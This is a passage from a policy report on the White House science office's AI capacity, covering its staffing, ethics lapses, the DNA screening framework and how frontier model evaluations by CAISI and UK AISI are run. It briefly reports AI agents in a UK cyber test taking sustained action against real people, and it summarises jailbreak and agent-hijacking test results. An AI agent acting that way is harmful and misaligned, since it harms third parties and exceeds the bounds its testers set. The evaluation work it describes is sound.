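OSTP can also call on the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI), a research center outside the White House that does analysis for it. OSTP's staff and budget figures do not include STPI, whose funding comes through the NSF and was $4.74 million in fiscal year 2022. STPI had about 40 full-time employees that year, compared with 26 FTEs on OSTP's own payroll.

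Congress created the institute in legislation for fiscal year 1991 as the Critical Technologies Institute. The Defense Department funded it, OSTP sponsored it, and the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, ran it. In 1998 Congress renamed it and made the NSF the main sponsor. The Institute for Defense Analyses, another nonprofit, has managed it since 2003.

STPI's duties resemble OSTP's analytical duties. Its staff collect information on developments in science and technology in the United States and abroad, analyze what the government spends on research, and study ways to keep the country strong in new technologies. If the OSTP director asks, they also give technical help to PCAST's panels and to committees of agency officials. The NSF and its governing board, the National Science Board, can use STPI too, so its 40 people are not reserved for OSTP.

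Some of those duties come close to checking other people's tests of AI models, though none amounts to running tests. A few STPI analysts with the right background could spend two months on a company's safety report, while a White House staffer with a dozen other subjects to cover would not have the time. The analysts would also probably stay when a president leaves, since they work for the Institute for Defense Analyses rather than the White House.

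The staff and budget figures are four years old, so it is unclear how much of this capacity remains. The administration at the time had requested an increase to $5.68 million for fiscal year 2023. The NSF's own budget now looks vulnerable. According to the House Science Committee, the Trump administration wants to cut the foundation's regular yearly funding by $4.8 billion in fiscal year 2027, to $4.0 billion. Congress may refuse, but if it agrees, STPI would compete for money with the grants that are the NSF's main business.

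### The dispute over Eric Schmidt's money

In March 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had helped pay for people working in Biden's OSTP. The money went through the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that lent staff to the government as IPA appointees. At least two of them worked at OSTP, one as chief of staff for six weeks. Later that year Politico reported that Schmidt's contributions had supported more than two dozen officials across the administration.

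The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argued that this was a serious conflict of interest, because people whose salaries Schmidt supported could shape policy in fields where he had money at stake. According to press accounts and a whistleblower complaint that Blevins and Roan cite, OSTP's own lawyers also raised possible conflicts over the course of a year involving Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, and were bullied for it by the director at the time, Eric Lander. Most coverage of Lander's resignation concerned his treatment of staff in general rather than the funding.

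Schmidt Futures rejected the charge of undue influence. It said it was one of more than 20 contributors to the federation's fund, and that OSTP was "chronically underfunded" and had long brought in outside experts. It also pointed to the 1976 Act, which requires the director to use the personnel of public and private organizations as fully as possible, with their consent.

The reply is right that the Act lets OSTP borrow people from private organizations, and successive administrations have done so. But Congress wrote that passage to avoid duplicated effort and expense, and the passage does not address donors who fund the organization lending the staff. The rules on IPA appointments have a similar gap. They bar a technology company from lending OSTP an employee but allow a nonprofit to do so, even if some of the nonprofit's money comes from someone with a large stake in technology companies.

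A pooled fund weakens the link between a donor and any one appointee, but an appointee who hopes to go back to the nonprofit, or to work in the same field afterward, still has a reason not to annoy the people who fund it. None of this shows that Schmidt's money changed a decision. Blevins and Roan suggest that Congress ask whether anybody violated a conflict-of-interest policy and, if so, what OSTP did about it.

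Later inspections found more ordinary failings. When the Office of Government Ethics sampled confidential financial reports from 2024, about a third were late, and OSTP had failed to collect six of them for nine to thirteen months. Two of the filers were newcomers with a conflict of interest that OSTP had failed to address. Nearly all the 2025 reports were on time, and the inspectors found no unaddressed conflicts in them. OSTP had also failed to give half of the outside advisers in the 2024 sample their initial ethics training, but it trained all seven new advisers in 2025, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Review Follow-Up Report* (2026).

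These lapses seem to have happened because a small office had fallen behind. But a company's safety report is worth a lot of money to the company, so a reviewer's financial interests should be known before the review begins rather than nine months later.

### Short terms and AI expertise

Borrowed staff leave when their terms end, sometimes several at once. Early in the first Trump administration, CBS News reported that OSTP's science division was empty because its last three employees had left. Grant's *White House Science Office in Flux* quoted an administration official who denied that the office had nobody left to work on science and said it still had plenty of people with PhDs. The official confirmed, however, that the three had left because their prearranged terms had ended.

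Senior people also leave quickly. FedScoop reported that an AI adviser who joined OSTP in April 2025 had left by August, the month the office's second-in-command announced her departure. Both left soon after the administration published its AI plan, so the people who would have remembered the reasons behind it missed most of the work of carrying it out.

Rapid turnover has some advantages for work on frontier AI. A specialist's knowledge of the best models goes out of date within a year or two, and a newcomer from a good university laboratory may know more about current testing methods than a civil servant with ten years in the White House. Borrowed staff also know whom to call in the agencies or universities they came from. But an adviser reading a test report on a new model needs to know how earlier models did on similar tests, what their developers promised and whether warnings about them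 proved right. If everyone who handled those cases has left, OSTP has to rely on its files or on the developer's account.

The National AI Initiative Office, whose job was to coordinate AI work across the whole government, had few staff. The National AI Advisory Committee reported in May 2023 that for most of its existence the office had run on three full-time detailees and nine advisers in total. The committee recommended at least six permanent, full-time employees who knew both AI governance and how the executive branch works.

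Pay is another obstacle. About $200,000 a year, including benefits, is good compensation for an analyst in Washington, but leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Interesting work and a White House job will attract some people to OSTP for a year or two, but are less likely to keep them there for ten.

### What Congress could change

Blevins and Roan describe several ways Congress could change how OSTP finds staff. The most direct is to fund more permanent posts. Supporters have argued since at least 2004 that career staff would preserve the office's knowledge between presidents and help a new administration get started. Ten extra posts would cost roughly $2 million a year, a quarter of the office's present budget. That is very little by federal standards, but OSTP would first need to show that it could fill its existing posts.

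Congress could instead tell agencies to send more detailees. This would cost OSTP little or nothing and avoid the trouble with private donors. But agencies may be unwilling to give up good people, especially senior ones, and they now have fewer to send. APS News (2026) reported that the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12 percent between 2024 and 2025, after falling 8 percent over the previous 26 years.

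Detailees can also favor the agencies that employ them. This is a problem for AI because the civil servants best able to check a model evaluation are likely to work at the agencies that run evaluations. A detailee from NIST's testing center who reviewed the center's results for the president would be judging the work of colleagues and a future boss. The same person would be an excellent choice to review a company's own tests.

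Another option is to restrict what IPA appointees may do. Under current federal guidance, they can lead projects and assign work but cannot rate an employee's performance or take disciplinary action. The guidance does not specifically address making policy. Congress could bar IPA appointees from doing so. Such a ban would have made it very hard to defend an IPA appointee's six weeks as chief of staff. The drawback would be a smaller supply of experts, since people with good jobs elsewhere may not want to come to the White House if they have no say in policy. The Government Accountability Office found in January 2022 that IPA appointments across the government helped agencies fill gaps in highly technical skills.

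Closer oversight would be cheaper and do less damage. Congress could require OSTP to report how many people it has in each category, which nonprofits support their salaries and by how much, and what it does to prevent conflicts of interest. Blevins and Roan suggest similar questions. The answers would not add any experts to OSTP, but they would let outsiders see who had paid the person advising the president on a particular company's model.

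For AI, OSTP would probably do best with a few permanent specialists who keep the records and know the history, and a larger number of borrowed experts who bring current technical knowledge. It could borrow these experts from universities and nonprofit testing groups under existing rules. It would need to ask each of them who funds their work at their home institution, because AI companies and their investors fund a good deal of AI safety research.

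## What has the office done on AI, and who did the technical work?

OSTP has published major AI documents under every president since Barack Obama, although it has had few specialists of its own to write them. Some of these documents required forecasting where AI was heading, while others required more knowledge of biology, or of how federal agencies spend money, than of AI. The office's staff supplied part of the expertise and got the rest from agencies, universities and companies.

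### The 2016 reports

In October 2016 OSTP published two reports through the NSTC, the council of agencies it runs. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* dealt with policy and made 23 recommendations. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* set out what research the government should fund. White House economists did much of the work on a third report, published in December, about automation and jobs.

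The people who led work on the October reports knew the field well. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist then serving as deputy U.S. chief technology officer, led the policy report with Michael Garris of NIST. Lynne Parker, a robotics researcher then at the NSF, and Jason Matheny, who ran the intelligence agencies' research funding body, led the group that drafted the research plan. OSTP also held public workshops and received 161 replies to a request for comments.

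The policy report's main prediction about advanced AI has held up poorly. The report agreed with most experts in industry that machines were at least decades away from matching people across the full range of mental tasks, and concluded that worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. It also recommended that a group of agency officials watch for milestones, such as success at broader and less structured tasks, and report them to senior officials. Within seven years, companies were selling single models that could write software, pass a bar exam and explain a chemistry paper.

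The forecast was a fair summary of expert opinion in 2016, and better staff might not have improved it. The follow-up was weaker because Felten left when Obama did, three months later, and OSTP then went almost two years without a director. As a result, few people in the White House were watching for the milestones.

### The first Trump term and the National AI Initiative Office

Michael Kratsios began working on AI policy in these years. He joined the White House in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer and became chief technology officer in 2019 (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*). Parker came to OSTP in 2018 to work on AI.

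The earliest order in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration's online collection of its AI documents, is from February 2019. In it, Trump told agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets and to open more of their data and computing power to researchers. Little of this required a judgment about what AI systems could do. The most technical task, a plan for federal work on AI standards, went to NIST.

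Congress divided the work in a similar way in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021. It put the National AI Initiative Office inside OSTP to support the committees that coordinate AI research, act as a point of contact and explain the program to the public. Congress also told NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published two years later. Parker, the initiative office's first director, had the training to judge technical work, but her office had too few staff to study models itself.

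OSTP helped with one substantial piece of technical planning. With the NSF, it led a task force on a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computers and data for researchers who can't afford their own. In January 2023 the task force estimated that the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The task force's members, who came from universities, companies and agencies, supplied most of the expertise.

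### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP had more in-house expertise for the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which it published in October 2022. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, oversaw the work. Two computer scientists on her staff, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, had spent years studying how automated decisions can discriminate.

The office's nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights set out five principles. People should have safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination by algorithms, control over their data, notice when an automated system affects them, and a human alternative where appropriate. It included a long technical section on how to put these principles into practice, for example by testing a system before use and monitoring it afterward.

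The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights mainly concerned systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or bail. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks later, and public attention shifted to general-purpose models and what they might help people do. Much of the Blueprint's advice on testing still applied, but someone who can show that a hiring tool treats women unfairly does not necessarily know how to test whether a chatbot can help make a nerve agent. The Blueprint shows that OSTP can bring in good researchers and use them well, but also that their specialty can quickly stop being the most urgent one.

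### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

OSTP's most substantial work on a danger from advanced AI was a framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders. Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, gave OSTP 180 days to write it and assigned most of the technical work on frontier models to other agencies. The Commerce Department was to collect safety test results from developers, NIST to write testing guidelines, and the Energy Department to build tools for judging whether a model could assist with nuclear or biological threats. The Department of Homeland Security was to assess how far AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, in consultation with OSTP and the Energy Department.

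A researcher who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by mail. The same service could help somebody build a virus. In 2018 a Canadian team reported reconstructing horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces ordered for about $100,000. AI could make such misuse easier. A chatbot could coach a person with little training through choosing, ordering and assembling the pieces. Specialized design software could also suggest versions of a toxin that still work but don't match what order-screening programs are built to detect.

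Screening is attractive because an attacker still needs the DNA, whatever advice they get from a chatbot. OSTP could therefore reduce the risk without first determining exactly how much a particular model helps attackers.

The office could build on existing work. The Department of Health and Human Services had issued screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in October 2023, and many of the large suppliers had been checking orders voluntarily since 2009 through an industry consortium. Biden told OSTP to draw on existing guidance and consult other departments, and told NIST to work with industry on technical standards. Deciding which genes make a microbe dangerous takes microbiologists and specialists in comparing DNA sequences, and most of the relevant experts worked outside the White House.

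OSTP published the framework on April 29, 2024, almost exactly on time. A supplier that followed it would do the following for each order:

1. Compare the sequence with known ones and flag it if the closest match was a pathogen or toxin already under federal control.
2. Check who the customer was and, for a flagged order, whether the customer had a legitimate use for it.
3. Report the order to the government if it looked suspicious.
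4. Keep a record of the order and protect it from theft.

Makers of benchtop machines that print DNA had to take similar precautions.

Choosing the minimum length of DNA to check was difficult. The framework initially set it at 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of the genetic code, and was to lower it to 50 in October 2026. Customers can evade a long minimum by splitting a dangerous gene into shorter pieces and ordering them separately. Lowering the minimum catches more of these attempts but also produces more false alarms, because 50 nucleotides encode only about 16 protein building blocks, and harmless organisms may share such a short stretch. Delaying the change gave suppliers time to improve their software. The list of worrying sequences was also to expand in October 2026 to include others known to make an organism harmful.

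OSTP could not order suppliers to do any of this, so it used the government's power as a funder of research. From April 26, 2025, agencies that fund life sciences research were to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that had declared they were following the framework. Buyers using private money could still go elsewhere, and at first the government would largely have to take suppliers' word that they were complying, which was a serious weakness. In a 2023 test that the FBI approved, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

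Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. On May 5 he told OSTP to revise or replace the DNA framework within 90 days. He kept the framework's central idea, making screening a condition of federal research money, but wanted stronger enforcement, including the possible loss of life sciences funding for up to five years. OSTP missed the August deadline, although its July AI plan also called for mandatory screening by institutions with federal research funding. The office's current memoranda do include one on screening.

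The delay mattered because AI was already making the screening problem harder. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins, and that existing screening software missed many of the rewritten versions. Updated software caught about 97 percent of those judged most likely to work. A list of known sequences therefore isn't enough, and someone has to keep testing the software against new design tools.

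The framework is probably the best evidence that OSTP can do useful work on frontier AI without a laboratory. The office's staff took advice from biologists and suppliers, chose workable thresholds and found a way to make companies care about them, though the rules proved harder to keep in force than to write.

### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. OSTP led its development and drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). The plan is mostly about removing regulations, building data centers and selling American AI abroad. It also acknowledges that the most powerful models might soon create new national security risks, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

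They asked NIST's testing center to evaluate frontier models with other agencies, and recommended research on how models work and how to control them, rather than trying to measure those risks themselves. This was a sensible use of a small policy office, but it meant that the technical answers would come later and from outside the office.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Energy Department runs the technical work, using its national laboratories and supercomputers, and had to propose at least 20 scientific challenges for the program. OSTP provides general leadership, brings in other agencies, and deals with companies, universities and foreign governments. The administration aims to double the output of American research and development within a decade.

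By July 2026, commitments to the program had grown to more than $5 billion. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies. When Representative Zoe Lofgren asked Kratsios that month whether the administration was diverting funds that Congress had voted for other purposes in 2026, he said he was "not familiar with those details", according to COSSA's *House and Senate Committees Hold Hearings on the State of American Science*. OSTP may well leave the accounts to the agencies, but this is a surprising gap in knowledge for the program's overall leader.

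Genesis is the largest AI project in which OSTP has a leading part, and its purpose is to use AI rather than to assess its dangers. It could still help with assessing them, since people who run AI experiments on government supercomputers learn a lot about what models can and can't do, but OSTP would have to arrange for some of these people to advise on model risk.

### The August 2026 strategy

In August 2026 OSTP's director issued a national security strategy for science and technology, as Congress requires after each new National Security Strategy. The 24-page document names 15 critical areas, including "artificial intelligence and autonomy", which it divides into 12 subfields. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the strategy does not mention open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Stan also reported that OSTP still owed an AI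 plan, in which it would have to decide where such models fit.

Compiling a list of this kind takes broad knowledge of many technologies, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular model is safe to release. Open-weight models raise one of the hardest questions in frontier AI, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Kratsios was addressing competition when he told Congress in January that Chinese companies publish their models because they are behind and want users, and that the United States should have strong open models too. The owed plan would be a good place to say how capable a model can be before publishing it becomes too risky, and who should decide.

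### Who has held the AI posts

Few of the people with senior AI roles at OSTP since 2023 had done AI research. The table covers only the best-known people in these roles.

| Person | Role | Time in role | Background | AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arati Prabhakar | Director | Fall 2022 to January 2025 | Applied physicist; ran NIST and the Pentagon research agency DARPA; venture capital | No |
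| Deirdre Mulligan | Principal deputy U.S. chief technology officer | Until January 2025 | Law professor specializing in privacy | No |
| Wade Shen | Director, National AI Initiative Office | Later part of Biden's term | Language technology research at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory; DARPA | Yes |
| Michael Kratsios | Director | Since March 2025 | Investment and technology companies; government | No |
| Lynne Parker | Principal deputy director | Early 2025 to August 2025 | Computer scientist; robotics | Yes |
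| Sriram Krishnan | Senior policy adviser for AI | Early 2025 to June 2026 | Software products; venture capital | No |
| Dean Ball | Senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology | April to August 2025 | Think tanks | No |
| Ethan Klein | U.S. chief technology officer | Trump's choice in 2025 | Doctorate in nuclear science and engineering | No |

Kratsios has a bachelor's degree in politics from Princeton and was chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel, according to Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*. He told the House committee that he had also spent a year as an investment banker. As a managing director at Scale AI, he saw more closely than most officials have how companies build and test models, which is useful experience but not the same as having designed the tests.

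Ball has described himself as the main staff drafter of the Action Plan. He spent more than six years at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, according to ExecutiveGov's *Dean Ball Named Senior Policy Adviser at White House S&T Office*. He then researched AI policy at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* reported in June 2026, less than a year after he left OSTP, that he would lead a new OpenAI team on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance.

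MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Dean Ball as Senior AI Emerging Tech Advisor* named Kratsios and Krishnan as members of the team Ball joined in April 2025. Krishnan left at the end of June 2026, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Of those three, only Kratsios remained. Parker, the office's most experienced AI researcher, had left the previous summer. OSTP has not published a current staff list, so outsiders cannot tell how many AI specialists now work under Kratsios and Klein, or whether any of them has tested a frontier model. Detailees with the right experience could be doing good work there without the public knowing.

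A policy background is useful at OSTP because somebody has to know how to get a decision through the White House, and a machine learning researcher may not be good at that. Lawyers and investors also bring useful knowledge of regulation and markets. But people with these backgrounds will usually need help to tell a strong test from a weak one. Under Biden and in the first half of 2025, OSTP had at least one senior person who could have given that help, but it is not clear that it has one now.

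### What Kratsios told Congress

Kratsios appeared before the House Science Committee twice in 2026. In his written statement for the January 14 hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026), he described OSTP's job as coordinating the plan's implementation across the government. He said the administration was approaching AI "not with fear, but with responsible boldness", and did not discuss testing frontier models.

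Representative Sarah McBride asked about standard documents for reporting a model's test results. In their exchange, Kratsios complained of "an unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models" (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). He said that most organizations would use smaller models, adapted to a specific purpose with data that frontier models had not been trained on. He thought NIST could do the most good by developing methods that anyone in finance, health care or agriculture could use to test their own models.

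He had a point about everyday use. A hospital that adapts a model to read patient records needs to test it on patient records, and it won't learn much from a national security test of the original. But frontier models deserve special attention because new and dangerous abilities are likely to appear in them first. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, the government needs to know before anyone adapts the model for farming. NIST needs good measurement methods for both kinds of testing, so the choice between them is mainly about money and staff.

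Representative George Whitesides asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. He said it was probably irresponsible not to have a plan. Kratsios did not describe one. He said the government should fund researchers working on the problem, and that regulating "hypothetical harms" without proof could do more harm than good. Funding research is a reasonable start, but a government that intends to wait for proof should also decide what would count as proof and who should look for it.

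Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, asked whether Nvidia's H200 chips, which the administration had agreed to sell to China under limits, could help design nuclear or biological weapons. Kratsios had earlier explained the limits in detail, including a cap of half the volume sold to American customers. He replied to Foster that China already had chips capable of such work. That addressed whether the sale would give China a new ability, but Foster was concerned that more chips would let it do more of the same work. Resolving that concern would require an estimate of how much computing power such projects need.

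Kratsios referred members to other agencies on many other questions. When they asked why federal agencies were using Grok, a chatbot that had produced sexual images of real people without their consent, he said he had no part in procurement and pointed to guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. He also referred a question about what counts as "truthful" AI output to the budget office, and questions about possible changes to export controls and job losses at NIST to the Commerce Department. He was mostly correct about who was responsible, but Lofgren had a fair complaint when she reminded him that he was the president's chief science adviser, since an adviser can have a view on whether a chatbot is fit for government use without being involved in buying it.

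By the July 22 hearing, Trump had issued an order on the security of advanced AI, and Kratsios sounded more favorable to testing. When Representative Jay Obernolte asked whether NIST's testing center had enough resources, Kratsios said the government needed to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" to test and evaluate models, which took money, FedScoop reported. He acknowledged that they could easily earn more in the private sector. GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science* also reported that he thought NIST's evaluation work would benefit from more resources. The administration had already requested a funding increase for 2027, including $5 million to research frontier models and publish evaluations of them, according to the House Science Committee.

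In his written testimony, published by the House Science Committee, Kratsios discussed research grants, manufacturing and the Genesis Mission, but not the risks of frontier models. He was presenting *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report OSTP had released the day before. AERA's *OSTP Releases “Science* (2026) lists the use of AI in science as one of the report's four themes.

Foster returned to recursive self-improvement at the same hearing. According to Kuo (2026) in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*, he worried that a small and insular group was steering AI policy. He also objected to merging the Energy Department's scientific advisory committees into a single committee, which might have only one expert in a field such as fusion. If OSTP has few specialists of its own, it depends more on panels like these.

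### Which frontier questions has OSTP answered?

OSTP has mostly addressed what the government should do. It has said that suppliers should screen DNA orders, that agencies should test frontier models, and that the country should fund research on controlling AI. Under Kratsios, it has also said that the government should not regulate dangers nobody has yet demonstrated. Its clearest statement about AI capabilities was the 2016 forecast, which repeated the prevailing view among outside experts.

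OSTP has left others to answer questions that require measurement, such as how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, whether its safeguards hold under attack, and how fast AI is speeding up AI research. None of OSTP's main AI documents from 2016 to 2026 reports a test by the office on a frontier model, or a detailed review of someone else's test. Its staff may have reviewed test results privately for the president, but confidentiality would keep those reviews from the public.

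Congress designed OSTP to work through the agencies, so referring technical questions to them is often the right decision. This approach worked well for the DNA framework because the biology was fairly mature and OSTP could draw on more than a decade of screening experience. Tests of frontier models are newer, and experts still disagree about what many of the results mean. OSTP's public record since August 2025 gives little sign of who in the office could question those results.

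## What does it take to evaluate the risks of a frontier model?

To question a test of a frontier model, an adviser has to know how testers run one and where they can go wrong. Testers first state the harm they are worried about and get access to the model. They build or choose tasks, draw out the model's full ability, and find a baseline to compare the results with. Then they grade the results, judge what the grades mean for real harm, and write advice. The work takes less computing than one might expect, but it requires specialists with rare experience and, for an unreleased model, the cooperation of the company that made it.

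### Stating the harm and getting the model

Evaluators can only test a model for a specific harm, such as a criminal gang shutting down a hospital's computers. They have to establish what the gang can already do without the model and which part of the attack it finds hard. That takes people who know how real attacks work, and the intelligence agencies may have the best information about what attackers are attempting. Secrecy matters even more for biological weapons, because a list of the points where amateurs usually fail would help other amateurs. According to a UK government factsheet, cybersecurity experts and defense scientists work closely with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the government. OSTP could manage this step, because it can call agency experts to a meeting and its staff have handled secret technology before, as in Keyworth's study of Stealth.

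Anyone can download a model with open weights. To test an unreleased closed model, testers need the developer's consent or a law that compels access, and OSTP has no power to compel it. Testers also need a version without the filters that companies add to block dangerous requests. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or a filter stopped it.

Limited access also makes the results less certain. In July 2026, UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST's testing center was then called, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had not yet published the weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's hosting arrangements led the two bodies to run only some of their cyber tests. They based its overall cyber score on a single benchmark, a fixed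 set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that score was less certain than those of other models.

### Tasks, tools and comparisons

That benchmark, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and covers 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Given a flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The most powerful attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable models built such an attack for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 did so for none.

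The testers also used The Last Ones, a mock corporate network of about 20 machines with a planned 32-step attack route. This test comes much closer to the hospital question. Experts have to build such networks, and then build harder ones, because four publicly released closed models had already completed this one. CAISI had a similar problem in its early work on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. It concluded that testers have to keep adapting their attacks, since a system that blocks the known ones may still have other weaknesses.

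Testers next have to get the best performance they can from the model. They connect it to software that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. They also limit how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, it may use. A low limit makes a capable model look weak. UK AISI and CAISI allowed 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts on The Last Ones, or as many as a billion tokens for one model. A billion tokens would cost about $3,500 at the output price that CAISI (2026) listed for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, $3.48 per million. A model ten times as expensive would cost about $35,000, which OSTP could afford. A full set of tests costs more, and testers who run an open-weight model themselves must rent high-end chips, but the cost of computing isn't the main reason a small White House office can't do this work.

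The bigger obstacles are finding people who can build the tasks and a safe place to run them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AI agents were given internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. UK AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, and several of its teams worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tighten internet controls and monitor tests live before most testing resumed around the start of October. An office with 33 paid posts could not spare several teams for this work, and the White House would be a bad place to run tests that risk a similar accident.

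A score is also hard to interpret without comparisons. Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models got to 28.5 and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, got to 11. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. Comparing a model with older ones is easy, but comparing it with people is slow because testers must recruit volunteers with the right level of skill and wait while they work. In the example of the gang and the hospital, those volunteers would be mediocre hackers with ordinary tools.

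### From grades to advice

A computer can grade a mock attack by checking whether it worked, but written answers are harder to grade. Testers often have another AI model judge whether an answer complied with a harmful request. An expert should also check a sample of the answers, because an answer can comply at length and still be wrong.

Evaluators need more caution when judging real harm. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network. They didn't claim more than that because the test's mock network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its builders had deliberately included. The people who can say whether a typical hospital is better defended than that probably work in health or cybersecurity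 agencies.

Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27, four days after the assessment came out. An American president could hardly stop that, so practical advice would have focused on helping likely victims fix their systems in time. OSTP is well placed to write such advice, which requires few people and no computing power, if it gets the assessment results early enough.

### One evaluation from start to finish

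The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on June 16, 2026. CAISI published its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. CAISI set out to measure the model's abilities, safeguards and resistance to attack, and to compare it with earlier frontier models. It did not start from a specific harm like the hospital attack, so readers have to connect the results to such harms themselves.

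CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve the same one to its customers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for mistakes in the setup. Small choices affected the results. For example, the model scored 5 to 10 percent lower on math problems without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI ran the American models with their outer filters off to measure their full ability.

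CAISI used nine benchmarks to measure ability. The table gives the scores on five of them, in percent. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and GPT-5.5 is from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
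| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix problems in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 and the other three models all score above 90 percent on the science questions, so those questions no longer separate strong models from very strong ones. The gap is much wider on PortBench, which CAISI built itself and has not made public, so developers are unlikely to have trained on it. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

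CAISI combined the results using a method that psychologists use for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted these values to the scores of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On the scale it published, 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. On a separate scale for cyber tasks, it scored about the same as Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

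The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI tried to hijack it with the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks and never succeeded. It resisted attacks tailored to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American models.

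A reader could fairly conclude that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, that it was some months behind the leading American models, and that it would help a hacker who avoided openly criminal language. CAISI also pointed out that anyone who hosts the model can remove its refusals.

The results did not show that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a biological weapon, because CAISI graded the biology answers for willingness and detail but not for accuracy. A confident wrong answer would have counted against the model as much as a correct one. The hospital question also remained unanswered, because CAISI did not report a mock-network result for GLM-5.2 until the Kimi K3 assessment. Testers also find only the problems they look for. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that the behavior and security of Chinese models can differ in ways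 that ordinary evaluations may miss.

### Reading the numbers

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's published results suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more believable because it committed to its tests in advance and some of them weren't public. But the estimate is an average over five fields, with math and abstract reasoning each counting as much as hacking. UK AISI looked at hacking alone and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. A president who wants to know when criminals will have free use of today's best hacking models needs UK AISI's figure, and could lose up to four months of preparation by relying on CAISI's.

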